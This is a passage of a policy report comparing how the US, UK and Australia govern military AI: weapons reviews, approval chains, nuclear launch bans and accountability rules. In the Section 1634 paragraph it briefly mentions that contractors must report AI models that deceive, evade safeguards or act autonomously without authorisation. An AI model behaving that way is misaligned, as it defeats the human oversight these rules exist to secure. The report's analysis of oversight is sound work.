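- give operators enough information about the system's status and logic to control it;
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and what the operators did.

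The first three apply only "when appropriate given system design", which comes close to letting manufacturers avoid them through design choices. A manufacturer could build a loitering munition without a data link and then argue that a way to call off the attack would be inappropriate for that design. Sometimes this would be reasonable, since a link can reveal a launch crew's position. But the clause does not require anyone to justify the choice in writing, and without a written justification a reviewer will struggle to tell whether the link was left out for military reasons or to save money on parts.

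The record-keeping duty lacks that second qualifier and may be the most useful of the five. After a strike on an ambulance, an investigator could use the records to compare what the software detected with what the operator saw and did. The Arms Control Association reports that the text would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because they can expose a fault before it kills anyone.

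The bill would also require the secretary to arrange regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets manually. Operators who have lost this skill are unlikely to catch the software's mistakes. The secretary would have to give operators a way to report an unreliable weapon or a poor interface without fear of reprisal.

Under Section 1634, some suppliers would also have to report worrying behaviour by their models, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. The section covers contractors with at least $100 million in AI contracts if they, or the developer of a model they use, have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and the secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Under the Pentagon's voluntary toolkit, a programme manager who learned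 of the same behaviour would not have to report it outside the programme.

### A wider review with fewer approvers

The Arms Control Association describes the Senate text as codifying the directive's review process. Its criteria are close to the directive's, including the limits on time and area, but its procedure differs in several ways.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee text (2026) |
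|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories | Autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities, apart from exemptions |
| Who decides | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
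| How long approval lasts | No fixed period; substantial changes need new approval | Three years; it extends to "substantially similar" variants |
| Who can change the rule | The department's leadership | Congress |

The bill's wider scope would cover software that proposes targets, which the directive mostly leaves out. Weapons that the directive exempts would also need a review, unless the bill itself exempted them. Renewing approval every three years for all 378 uses of AI known to the CDAO would take 126 reviews a year, not counting new systems, although exemptions would lower that number.

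The text is weaker than the directive on who decides. The under secretary for policy would lose the right to refuse, and the vice chairman would only be consulted. The remaining reviewer oversees the CDAO and has orders to run the Barrier Removal Board, so the official responsible for adopting AI faster would also judge whether a weapon is ready. The secretary could instead designate someone of any rank. A single decision-maker is quicker and easier to hold to account, but the directive's three approvers come from different parts of the department, which makes it harder for one enthusiastic office to get a weapon approved.

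The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the two levels in the bill oddly measure a weapon's danger. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. These levels could help officials decide which weapons deserve most attention, but they do not specify how much judgment an operator must exercise over either kind. Bloomberg Law quotes a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the statute would depend on the same undefined word as the directive.

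Realistic testing would fall to the operational test office, which would need money and staff to do it. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Nuclear launch

In section 1638 of the 2025 act, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is law, but it is declaratory and names no official and sets no test. Still, it has outlasted the similar rule in President Biden's 2024 framework, which the White House has rescinded.

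The Senate text would add a prohibition on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Senate prohibition would not limit the president's authority to order a launch, and it would require little change from the armed forces, since official policy already keeps a person in that decision.

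The ban on launch decisions is clear partly because it doesn't cover earlier steps in the process, which are harder to regulate. Software could assess a missile warning, choose targets and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject the result. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the committee did not adopt that ban. A broad ban would be difficult to draft because it might also rule out software that helps analysts spot a false alarm.

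### The House version and the state of the bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The Arms Control Association describes it as less detailed. The bill instructs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to the department. NSPM-11 had already ordered an update, so the House bill would mainly add topics to consider and make the order to update harder to withdraw.

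Some House members wanted to go further. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in July. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence. The "or" loosens the requirement, because oversight alone would be enough.

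A second, much more concrete rule in their bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source that is not AI. An inspector could check whether they had done so. The rule would become harder to apply as AI spreads through intelligence work, because an apparently independent report might rest on another model's analysis. It would also slow a campaign of a thousand strikes a day, which supporters would probably see as an advantage.

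The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The last Senate floor action recorded in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a motion on 27 July to begin considering the committee's bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House-passed bill and the committee's own version, which suggests that the full Senate never passed a version. Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls the text that the House committee released that day final, while Aviation Week's title, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), is more cautious.

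Both chambers still had to approve a common text and send it to the president. The Senate committee's brief announcement does not identify which of its AI provisions survived the negotiations, so the June text is best read as a proposal that one committee endorsed.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned headquarters for drones and other autonomous weapons shows how far a secretary can go without Congress. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead the headquarters and that a team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up.

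According to Vincent, the memo of 30 November gave that team until 31 December to confer with Congress on the powers it wants, and until 7 January to propose a commander. Authorisation from Congress is probably most necessary for the command's service-like powers, such as buying equipment. The president has a general legal power to establish combatant commands, which Trump used in 2018 to order the return of Space Command. But Special Operations Command's power to buy some of its own equipment comes from a statute.

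If Congress does not pass legislation, the memo's fallback is to delegate "available" authorities, but a secretary can delegate only powers he already has. He could place existing drone programmes under the new headquarters and order the services to lend it staff. However, he could give it only money that Congress had approved, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

The timing makes delegation more likely. Negotiators released the annual defence bill three weeks before the deadline for conferring with Congress. The Senate committee's June version included a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, responsible for joint training, doctrine and force development. Congress often finishes these acts in December, so if the final act omits the command, the next one may well come after the command's target date of 1 October 2027.

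Accounts also differ on whether the June version required the command. The Arms Control Association says the committee mandated it, while a committee fact sheet quoted by The Washington Times (2026) uses the word "permitting".

The risk to human control is that weapons reach troops through a headquarters whose duties nobody has settled. A command working with borrowed powers could rely on the services for legal reviews and training certification or try to take them over, and Congress would have voted on neither arrangement. The Senate committee's review would avoid part of this problem because it applies to any autonomous weapon the department uses, whichever office bought it.

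### Durability against rigidity

A statute's most immediate effect would be inside the Pentagon. If Congress codified the weapons review, the Barrier Removal Board would clearly lack the power to waive it, and other officials could waive it only as far as the law allowed.

A statute would add less outside the Pentagon than it may seem. Courts rarely let outsiders challenge military decisions, so enforcement would fall mostly to Congress, which can withhold money. The same Senate bill would freeze 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's office travel budget until the secretary delivers an overdue missile strategy. Congress could attach a similar penalty to the yearly report on autonomous weapons. A president might also argue that some limits on using weapons in wartime intrude on the commander in chief's powers. That objection is weaker against rules on design, purchasing and reporting, because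 the Constitution gives Congress the power to fund and regulate the armed forces.

The drawback of a statute is that its mistakes last longer. Hegseth corrected his counter-drone guidance within weeks, whereas Congress's next regular chance to amend a defence act comes a year later. The three-year approval, for example, may be too long for targeting software that its developer retrains every month and needlessly short for a naval gun that has barely changed. The directive's test of substantial change suits both better, although it is vaguer. Congress could specify in law who gives approval and what records and reports are required, and let the department set the technical standards. This would keep most of the statute's durability while making mistakes in the standards easier to correct.

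The durability of a statute also extends to provisions that encourage the use of AI. Section 1647 begins by making it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. A later secretary who wanted to field fewer autonomous weapons could not delete that clause. The Arms Control Association reads the bill as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The clause may have helped to win Republican votes for the safeguards, and a statement of policy seldom creates an enforceable duty. But the safeguards depend on words such as "practicable" and "appropriate", which officials could interpret in light of the opening instruction to maximise use.

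## United Kingdom: a mandatory directive two years after the strategy

The British Ministry of Defence, like the Pentagon, wrote its own binding rules without waiting for a vote in the legislature, but its rules cover much more than weapons, the subject of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, published in November 2024, applies to almost all the AI that the ministry develops, buys or uses, including software for personnel departments. It covers programs that propose targets to an officer, which the American directive mostly leaves out. But the British approval process is looser and depends partly on criteria that outsiders cannot see.

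### From the strategy to the rulebook

British policy dates from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and a companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy statement contains five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They are firmly worded. For example, human responsibility for AI-enabled systems "must be clearly established", but the principle does not specify who must establish it.

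One of the strategy's concrete plans was to explore a distinct trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification where appropriate. The ministry was still exploring this in February 2024, and nine months later it acknowledged in JSP 936 that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role.

A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, examined the policy in 2023. The notice announcing its report, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, called for the slogan "ambitious, safe and responsible" to be "translated into practical implementation". The Ministry of Defence's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), promised a Joint Service Publication (JSP) in early 2024. JSPs are the ministry's standing rulebooks and apply across the armed services and the civil servants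 who support them.

The public version, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), appeared 29 months after the strategy. Staff had started using the rules before then. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a briefing by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were implementing the rules.

### "Must", "should" and tailoring

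JSP 936 has a directive (Part 1) and guidance (Part 2). In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible.

The requirements include legal advice at the start of a project, an ethical risk assessment, testing at the limits of a system's intended operating conditions, and monitoring in use. For each context of use, somebody must also set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. One of the firmest statements on human control, in a footnote, requires human involvement that "achieves meaningful human control" over an autonomous system's operation and effects. This is stricter than the American standard, which requires a design to *allow* people to exercise judgment.

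Some useful safeguards are only recommended practice, so a project team can omit them without breaking a compulsory rule. When software advises an operator, the team "should" identify other sources of information. An expert "should" check AI output that supports important or risky decisions. Both safeguards would help an officer judge a doubtful target.

A team that cannot meet a compulsory requirement may depart from it, which the ministry calls *tailoring*, but must assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note describes the JSP as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished, and advises teams that fall short to plan a route to compliance. That was realistic in 2024, but the text sets no deadline for complying and does not specify who must agree to the tailoring. In the United States, by contrast, waiving the senior review requires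 a decision by the deputy secretary and notice to Congress. A British project team can depart from a compulsory rule with much less scrutiny, although a serious departure should raise the project's risk rating.

The JSP does not list permitted or forbidden systems. According to the cover note, compliance depends on *how* a system does something, and the ministry thinks most concepts could eventually meet the rules. But staff must not adopt AI where they cannot assure its behaviour well enough for the risk involved.

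### Risk grades and approvals

Every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who approves the project.

| Ethical risk | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants; ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
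| Moderate or minor | The service, command or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision |

The layout of the published table leaves a little doubt about "severe", but it appears to belong with "critical".

The rating should reflect *residual* risk, the risk that remains if all planned controls are in place and working as intended. This approach is common in risk management and avoids sending every project to the highest level for approval. But it also lets a team lower the level of approval it needs by promising strong controls before anyone knows whether they work. A more cautious rule would set the level by the risk without controls, at least for weapons and targeting software.

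Under the JSP, AI used for "kinetic effects" (roughly, the use of physical force) merits special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. Staff must refer a weapon to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if its ethical risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department should own it. Weapons do not automatically go to the second permanent under secretary. The American directive sends certain types of weapon to senior officials whatever their risk rating. The British method can catch dangerous software that no list of weapon types would include, but it depends on honest and competent risk ratings.

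Outsiders know who approves a severe risk, but they cannot check the ratings or see what makes a risk severe, because the ministry put the framework for assessing ethical risk in Part 2. In mid-2025, *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, still described Part 2 as unavailable to the public.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must:

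- ensure that proper assurance is in place for all the organisation's AI projects;
- assign people with clear responsibilities and the right competence;
- identify and manage the risks when a project trades ethical safeguards against military effectiveness;
- check that foreign AI and data meet British policy;
- make sure that lines of accountability continue when a system moves to another organisation.

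The people responsible for "medium or high risk" projects must tell the officer about them. The five official ratings do not include "medium" or "high", so a manager with a moderate-risk project has to guess whether this duty applies.

The executive board of each organisation must send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. Senior leaders must also keep evidence for their decisions on ethical risk. The same under secretary approves the riskiest projects and chaired the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, at least when the government replied to the Lords. This gives one official a good overview, but the main recipient of the statements may be reading about projects that he or she approved.

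The senior officers have no general power to veto a project. *Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The nearest thing to a veto is at handover, when the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using a product, and could presumably decline. If a system causes severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, staff must halt its development or deployment until they can manage the risk, but the JSP does not specify who orders the halt.

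### Target-finding software from design to disposal

Suppose the Army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. The software would send possible matches to an artillery headquarters, where an analyst would check each one and an officer would decide whether to fire. The ministry lists object recognition in surveillance systems as an example of AI that the JSP covers.

During planning, the project team must identify the Army's senior officer for Responsible AI, take legal advice and identify everyone the software could affect, including civilians and the people under attack. It must analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the software, so that people remain in control of the effects. If the software has several modes, the team must assess how each would affect people, including modes the Army does not intend to use.

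Mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle could kill people, so the risk might be severe without controls. If the team assumes that the analyst will catch nearly all false matches, it might rate the residual risk as moderate. The Army itself could then approve the software. It is unclear whether a program that only proposes targets counts as AI in kinetic effects.

During development, the team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces and document the origin of all training data. The documentation duty would matter if the supplier used Ukrainian battlefield data. Britain gained access to that data in August 2026, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). The team must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, so that nobody evaluates the software on images used to train it.

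Testing must cover the intended operating conditions, their boundaries and realistic unusual cases, such as a combine harvester under a camouflage net. The team must also show that the software behaves safely outside those conditions. Users must take part in testing, but the JSP does not expressly require a trial of whether an analyst rejects false matches at the speed of a real battle, even though the moderate rating depends on the analyst doing so.

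Once the Army accepts the software, it must monitor the software's performance and surroundings. If the Army moves the software from open farmland to a city, it must re-examine how people control it. If the software behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must withdraw it until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level.

After retraining a model, the team must test its old behaviour as well as its new behaviour, because a model that learns to recognise a new vehicle can become worse at recognising familiar ones. A material change in the project's scope also requires a new ethical risk assessment, which could move the decision to a higher level.

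The JSP formally applies until the ministry retires a system, but it adds little on disposal. Security rules cover this stage, and planning should deal with obsolete hardware, software and data. No specific rule sets how long the Army must keep evidence that investigators might need if someone later complains about a strike.

### The JSP's answers to the seven questions

| Question | Answer in JSP 936 |
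|---|---|
| Who is bound? | All ministry staff, with specific duties for executive boards and senior officers. Suppliers have duties only through their contracts. |
| Which systems are covered? | Almost all AI, including decision support. Public search engines and low-risk office tools are outside it. Older systems should comply as far as possible. |
| What must be shown about human control? | Where people are involved in each context of use, who is responsible, and how people and AI share the tasks. There is no minimum time or other numerical test. |
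| Who approves? | Anyone from a delegated official to a minister, depending on the residual ethical risk. |
| Who may waive or change the rule? | Teams may tailor requirements after assessing the risk. The ministry's director general for delivery and strategy owns the text. |
| What is recorded and reported? | Evidence for risk decisions, and a yearly statement to the second permanent under secretary. The JSP does not require publication of either. |
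| What follows a breach? | Staff must halt or withdraw AI that poses unacceptable risks. The text sets no penalty for breaking the rules. |

The JSP's main strength is its broad scope, and Australia has since borrowed from the document. The American directive is clearer about approvals and waivers.

### What is known about compliance

The Ministry of Defence had appointed 18 senior officers by September 2024, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), which describe them as "all in the foothills of this journey together". The October 2025 progress report lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker.

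The Ministry of Defence based that report on the organisations' own assurance statements and found that implementation was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. Every statement identified a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. An Imperial College London study of AI assurance across British defence and security also found uneven maturity, and linked demand for outside assurance partly to skills shortages in government.

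The report does not give the number of AI systems in use, their risk ratings, or how often officials refused, tailored or halted a project. It ends with the ministry's promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text lists none. The Pentagon's record looks worse mainly because an outside auditor counted its unfinished tasks, whereas the British organisations assessed themselves and the ministry summarised the results. The ministry's admissions about staffing are credible because they are embarrassing, but readers cannot check from the published text its more favourable finding that governance matches the level of AI activity in each organisation.

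The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of what the ministry expects from suppliers. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (December 2025) record a suggestion from members of the ethics panel that the ministry use case studies to show who makes decisions about AI. Outsiders would learn more about the approval process from even two or three studies of weapons or targeting software, with sensitive details removed, than from another summary of the statements.

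The rules also need to keep pace with a larger programme. Cole and Wilkinson put planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030, and call for mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing compulsory, so their point about transparency is stronger. The ministry promised to review the JSP at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

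### The Lords committee and the missing definition

The Lords committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons "without further delay". Its proposed definition of a *fully* autonomous weapon closely followed the American one, but added the ability to identify targets and covered only lethal force. A *partially* autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement.

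The government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons for two main reasons. It feared that campaigners and other states would use any definition as the starting point for a treaty banning these weapons, and that adversaries would ignore the ban. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon *could* do might include systems whose controls prevent them from ever acting autonomously.

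The first reason is weaker than it looks, since the United States has had an official definition for years without banning any type of autonomous weapon. The second raises a real difficulty, but careful drafting could handle it, for instance by accounting for a weapon's different modes and the controls on each. Only nine months later, the ministry wrote a working description of an "autonomous system" for JSP 936. It covers any system, armed or not, that acts on high-level goals and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

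Because the JSP applies to AI in general, the ministry can use it to regulate a weapon without deciding whether the weapon is autonomous. A definition of autonomous weapons would still be useful for oversight. Without one, if a member of Parliament asks how many autonomous weapons the ministry has approved, it can answer that no such category exists.

On other points the committee had mixed success:

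- **Ethics panel.** It asked for more transparency about the panel's advice. The ministry promised to publish the minutes, and the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) confirm that it now does so routinely.
- **Legal reviews.** It wanted thresholds for repeating the Article 36 review of weapons that keep learning after deployment. The government accepted that a "material" change could require a new review but set no threshold, and Part 1 of the JSP does not supply one.
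- **Spending.** It asked for yearly figures on defence AI. The ministry replied that AI costs are hard to separate from the wider programmes that contain them, and that it was exploring ways to give a better picture.
- **Treaty.** It called for swift agreement on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The government maintained that existing humanitarian law was an effective framework, while supporting further talks at the United Nations.

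According to Computer Weekly, when the Lords debated the report in April 2024, some members wanted more caution and others wanted fewer restraints in order to get ahead of adversaries.

### Binding on the ministry, but not law

Like the Pentagon's directives, the JSP binds soldiers and officials through the chain of command and ordinary discipline, and the ministry can rewrite it without Parliament's approval. It does not bind intelligence agencies outside the ministry.

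A civilian injured in a strike could not sue simply because a team had skipped a test that the JSP requires. The civilian would need a separate legal ground, such as negligence or a breach of human rights law, and might then use the JSP as evidence of the care that the ministry considered necessary. English courts can also hold a public body to its published policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it, but the ministry could readily cite the tailoring provision to justify a departure.

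In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI from outside the ministry must meet the same standards as AI developed within it. Because the JSP gives officials no direct authority over suppliers, they have to write that requirement into contract terms. The organisations that contributed to the 2025 progress report described a pressing need for more consistent terms. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that recent reforms have made buying faster but have not necessarily dealt with AI's particular problems, such as behaviour that drifts after delivery. If a contract does not oblige the supplier to help monitor a model, the Army may lack the access it needs to meet its own duty.

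### The prime minister's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham plans to pursue it as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

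- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement concerns the most advanced civilian models, especially AI that could improve itself without human direction. It does not mention weapons or the armed forces. The word "always" would cover military systems as well as civilian ones, but the announcement does not commit the Ministry of Defence to anything new. Military systems could still benefit indirectly if the ministry buys models that independent experts have tested.

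For now the proposal is only a declaration, and its prospects are uncertain. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported in September that President Trump rejects the global AI rules Burnham wants from the G20, even as the two countries were building a partnership on military AI. If the compact extended to defence, the guardrail on independent checks would probably require more change in Britain than the others, because JSP 936 lets the ministry assess its own compliance.

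## Australia: department-wide policy settings in 2026

Australia released an AI policy for its defence organisation sixteen months after Britain's JSP 936. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported the release on 19 March. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which has a 2025 copyright date, is only eleven pages long but about as broad in scope as JSP 936. It makes an identifiable official accountable for each AI system throughout the system's life. But it does not explicitly give anyone the task of refusing a system, and it does not specify how much control a commander must have over a strike proposed by software. This second gap is especially awkward for Australia because its forces expect to fight alongside allies using software that Australians neither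 built nor tested.

### Legal reviews and ethics research before 2026

Before 2026, the main binding rule in this field applied to weapons in general. It was in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), a standing order from the department's top civil servant and the Chief of the Defence Force. The policy required staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in developing or buying a new or "materially modified" weapon. The lawyers had to review the weapon before it entered service. These provisions are public because of a freedom-of-information request, though officials blanked out most of the other pages as irrelevant.

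*ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (Australian Department of Defence, 2009), a doctrine manual, describes such instructions as prescriptive and as having legal standing, and adds that doctrine is not policy. Under the 2022 edition (Australian Department of Defence, 2022), the instruction also prevails over most other departmental documents on administrative matters.

The early ethics work had no comparable authority. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, found that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for defence. The closest equivalent was *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report developed from a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations. It covered who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, why they should trust it, how they can use it lawfully and how they record its actions. It included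 a checklist and a risk matrix, but did not represent the government's views.

Australia had also described its nine-stage "System of Control" for weapons to other governments in a 2019 working paper. The stages run from the legal framework and design, through testing and training, to an evaluation after use. The paper is a sensible account of how an armed force controls any weapon, but it does not bind programme managers. The government's civilian AI policy of September 2024 did not bind them either, because it exempted the defence portfolio (The Conversation, *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, 2026).

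### Scope and requirements

The 2026 settings apply to the department, the Australian Defence Force and the Australian Submarine Agency. They cover all AI for these bodies' use, from research to decommissioning, including targeting software even if it is not considered part of a weapon. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber operations, follows its own framework.

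The settings have three requirements: lawfulness, adherence to five "values-based principles", and controls in proportion to risk.

Under *lawfulness*, AI must comply with Australian and international law. Anyone developing or acquiring AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether, and at what stages, it needs an Article 36 review. This is less of an advance than The Conversation suggests when it calls the requirement a meaningful commitment that few states have enacted. Article 36 already bound Australia, and the 2020 instruction was stricter because it required a review before service, not just advice on whether to hold one. The new wording leaves room for further reviews when software changes but does not specify what would trigger them. It also covers only AI "in a weapon system". For a separate program that nominates targets, staff need only consider what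 legal obligations may apply.

Australia promotes legal reviews of weapons internationally. In *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), the Australian Government cited three annual expert workshops it had hosted on these reviews and promised not to deploy anything it could not use lawfully. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) considers such reviews essential but insufficient, and suggests that states explain when they conduct them and against which standards, even if they keep the results secret. A review can establish that a weapon has a lawful use, but whether an operator will have time to notice a wrong target is mostly a matter for testing and training.

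Individual accountability, which the first two requirements both address, is the most developed part of the settings. An identifiable *Accountable Officer*, such as a capability manager or design authority, answers for the actions and outcomes of each AI-enabled function. Accountability passes to a different officer when a system moves from acquisition into service. Officers may delegate their authority but remain accountable.

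*Proportionate controls* include testing, training and reviews after incidents. The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model", meaning how people and software interact and how people exercise control. The examples range from a human in the loop to "machine-machine teaming". The settings require no minimum level of human control for any use, including lethal force.

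The Defence AI Centre is supposed to put these settings into practice. Its tasks include both developing ways to monitor and assure compliance and accelerating the use of AI, so it has the same mixed incentives as the Pentagon's CDAO. InnovationAus (2024) reported in December 2024 that the centre had a small permanent staff and drew on experts elsewhere in the department. The settings do not give the centre the power to halt a project, and they set no deadline for it to issue guidance.

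### Duties and aims in the text

Some sentences in the settings create duties that an auditor could check:

- Staff working on AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity". The auditor could compare the date of the request with the project's timeline.
- Accountable Officers must document and accept a technology's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing over responsibility.
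- Officials must document each transfer of accountability.

Others are aims:

- "Human judgement and accountability is central" to lawful and responsible use. This assigns no task to anyone.
- Defence will manage risks through proportionate control measures. The settings give no way to measure what is proportionate.
- AI technologies "must perform reliably against well-defined use cases". Despite the "must", this is a demand on a machine. No official has to define the use cases or decide how reliable is reliable enough.

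A few sentences fall in between. For example, Accountable Officers "will" report on how they detect and correct unintended harm, but the settings do not specify to whom or how often.

### The settings' answers to the seven questions

| Question | Answer in the policy settings |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | All staff of the three organisations, with specific duties for Accountable Officers. Suppliers have none. |
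| Which systems are covered? | All AI for use by Defence, including decision support. |
| What must be shown about human control? | An appropriate control model and trained users. There is no test or minimum. |
| Who approves? | The Accountable Officer accepts the risks. No senior or independent official has to agree. |
| Who may waive or change the rule? | There is no waiver procedure. Defence will update the settings as technology and policy change. |
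| What is recorded and reported? | Risks, controls, delegations and handovers. The text requires no regular report to Parliament or the public. |
| What follows a breach? | The text sets no consequence. It lists outside bodies, such as parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, that already oversee Defence. |

The settings are weakest on approval. An Accountable Officer who manages an acquisition programme wants the system to succeed, but can accept its risks without asking anyone from another part of the department. The settings do make it easier to find out afterwards who accepted those risks.

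### Too thin or too strict?

The Conversation's main criticism is that the policy gives too little detail on implementation, monitoring, resourcing and reporting. The policy names testing as a key control but doesn't describe how anyone will test military AI, which can behave unpredictably outside the laboratory, or explain how the Army, Navy and Air Force will carry out its requirements. The Conversation concludes that it reads "more like a statement of intent" than the British and American policies, which came with implementation plans. This is mostly fair, although the policy's documentation duties go beyond a statement of intent. The Pentagon's unfinished Responsible AI tasks also show that having a plan doesn't guarantee implementation.

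Planned defence spending makes the gap more pressing. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) contrasts the policy with defence investment plans worth about A$425 billion over a decade, including A$12 billion to A$15 billion for uncrewed systems. The article, which draws on Turillazzi's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, proposes points at which software must wait for human review, a way to audit important decisions made with AI, and a public statement of what Australia will not automate. It covers the risk of escalation as well as unlawful strikes. In a crisis over Taiwan, fast alerts could push leaders to decide before the intelligence is complete.

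*Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (The Strategist, 2026) criticises the policy as too restrictive. Its author, whose company develops electronic warfare systems that keep learning in the field, argues that such systems cannot meet the policy's requirement for a "traceable" relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs. The author argues that officials who are personally accountable for behaviour they cannot predict would sensibly avoid fielding these systems, and warns that Australian forces will struggle to work with a US Army that is dropping detailed specifications.

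The author has a commercial interest but makes a valid point. The settings make controls proportionate to risk, but they require traceability for every system and do not say that any official can waive it, even for a jammer that briefly cuts a drone's radio link. The author would instead judge officials by how rigorously they tested and supervised a system. This standard is reasonable, but it depends on testing rules that the settings do not supply.

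### Guidance since March

Defence appears to have published no implementing guidance by early December 2026, though it may have issued some internally. In April, the department's web page on AI contained only the settings and an email address for the Defence AI Centre. The Cove, the Army's professional forum, describes the relevant doctrine as still under review.

*From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas 2026) summarises an August podcast in which Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and his colleague Andrew Seedhouse described some of Defence's practice. They said that experimental systems run on ranges with physical limiters, and that office systems stay in isolated test environments until they pass vetting. They also said that commanders make the final decision and can trace each option back to its source data. These safeguards are more concrete than most of those in the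 policy settings, but describing them in a podcast does not oblige project teams to use them.

### Whose standard applies in a coalition?

The Cove argues that Australia has not chosen a standard of human control in its published doctrine. Australia's partners each use their own wording, and Australia did not join the 42 states that endorsed "meaningful human control" in 2025. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whichever standard a partner has built into its targeting tool.

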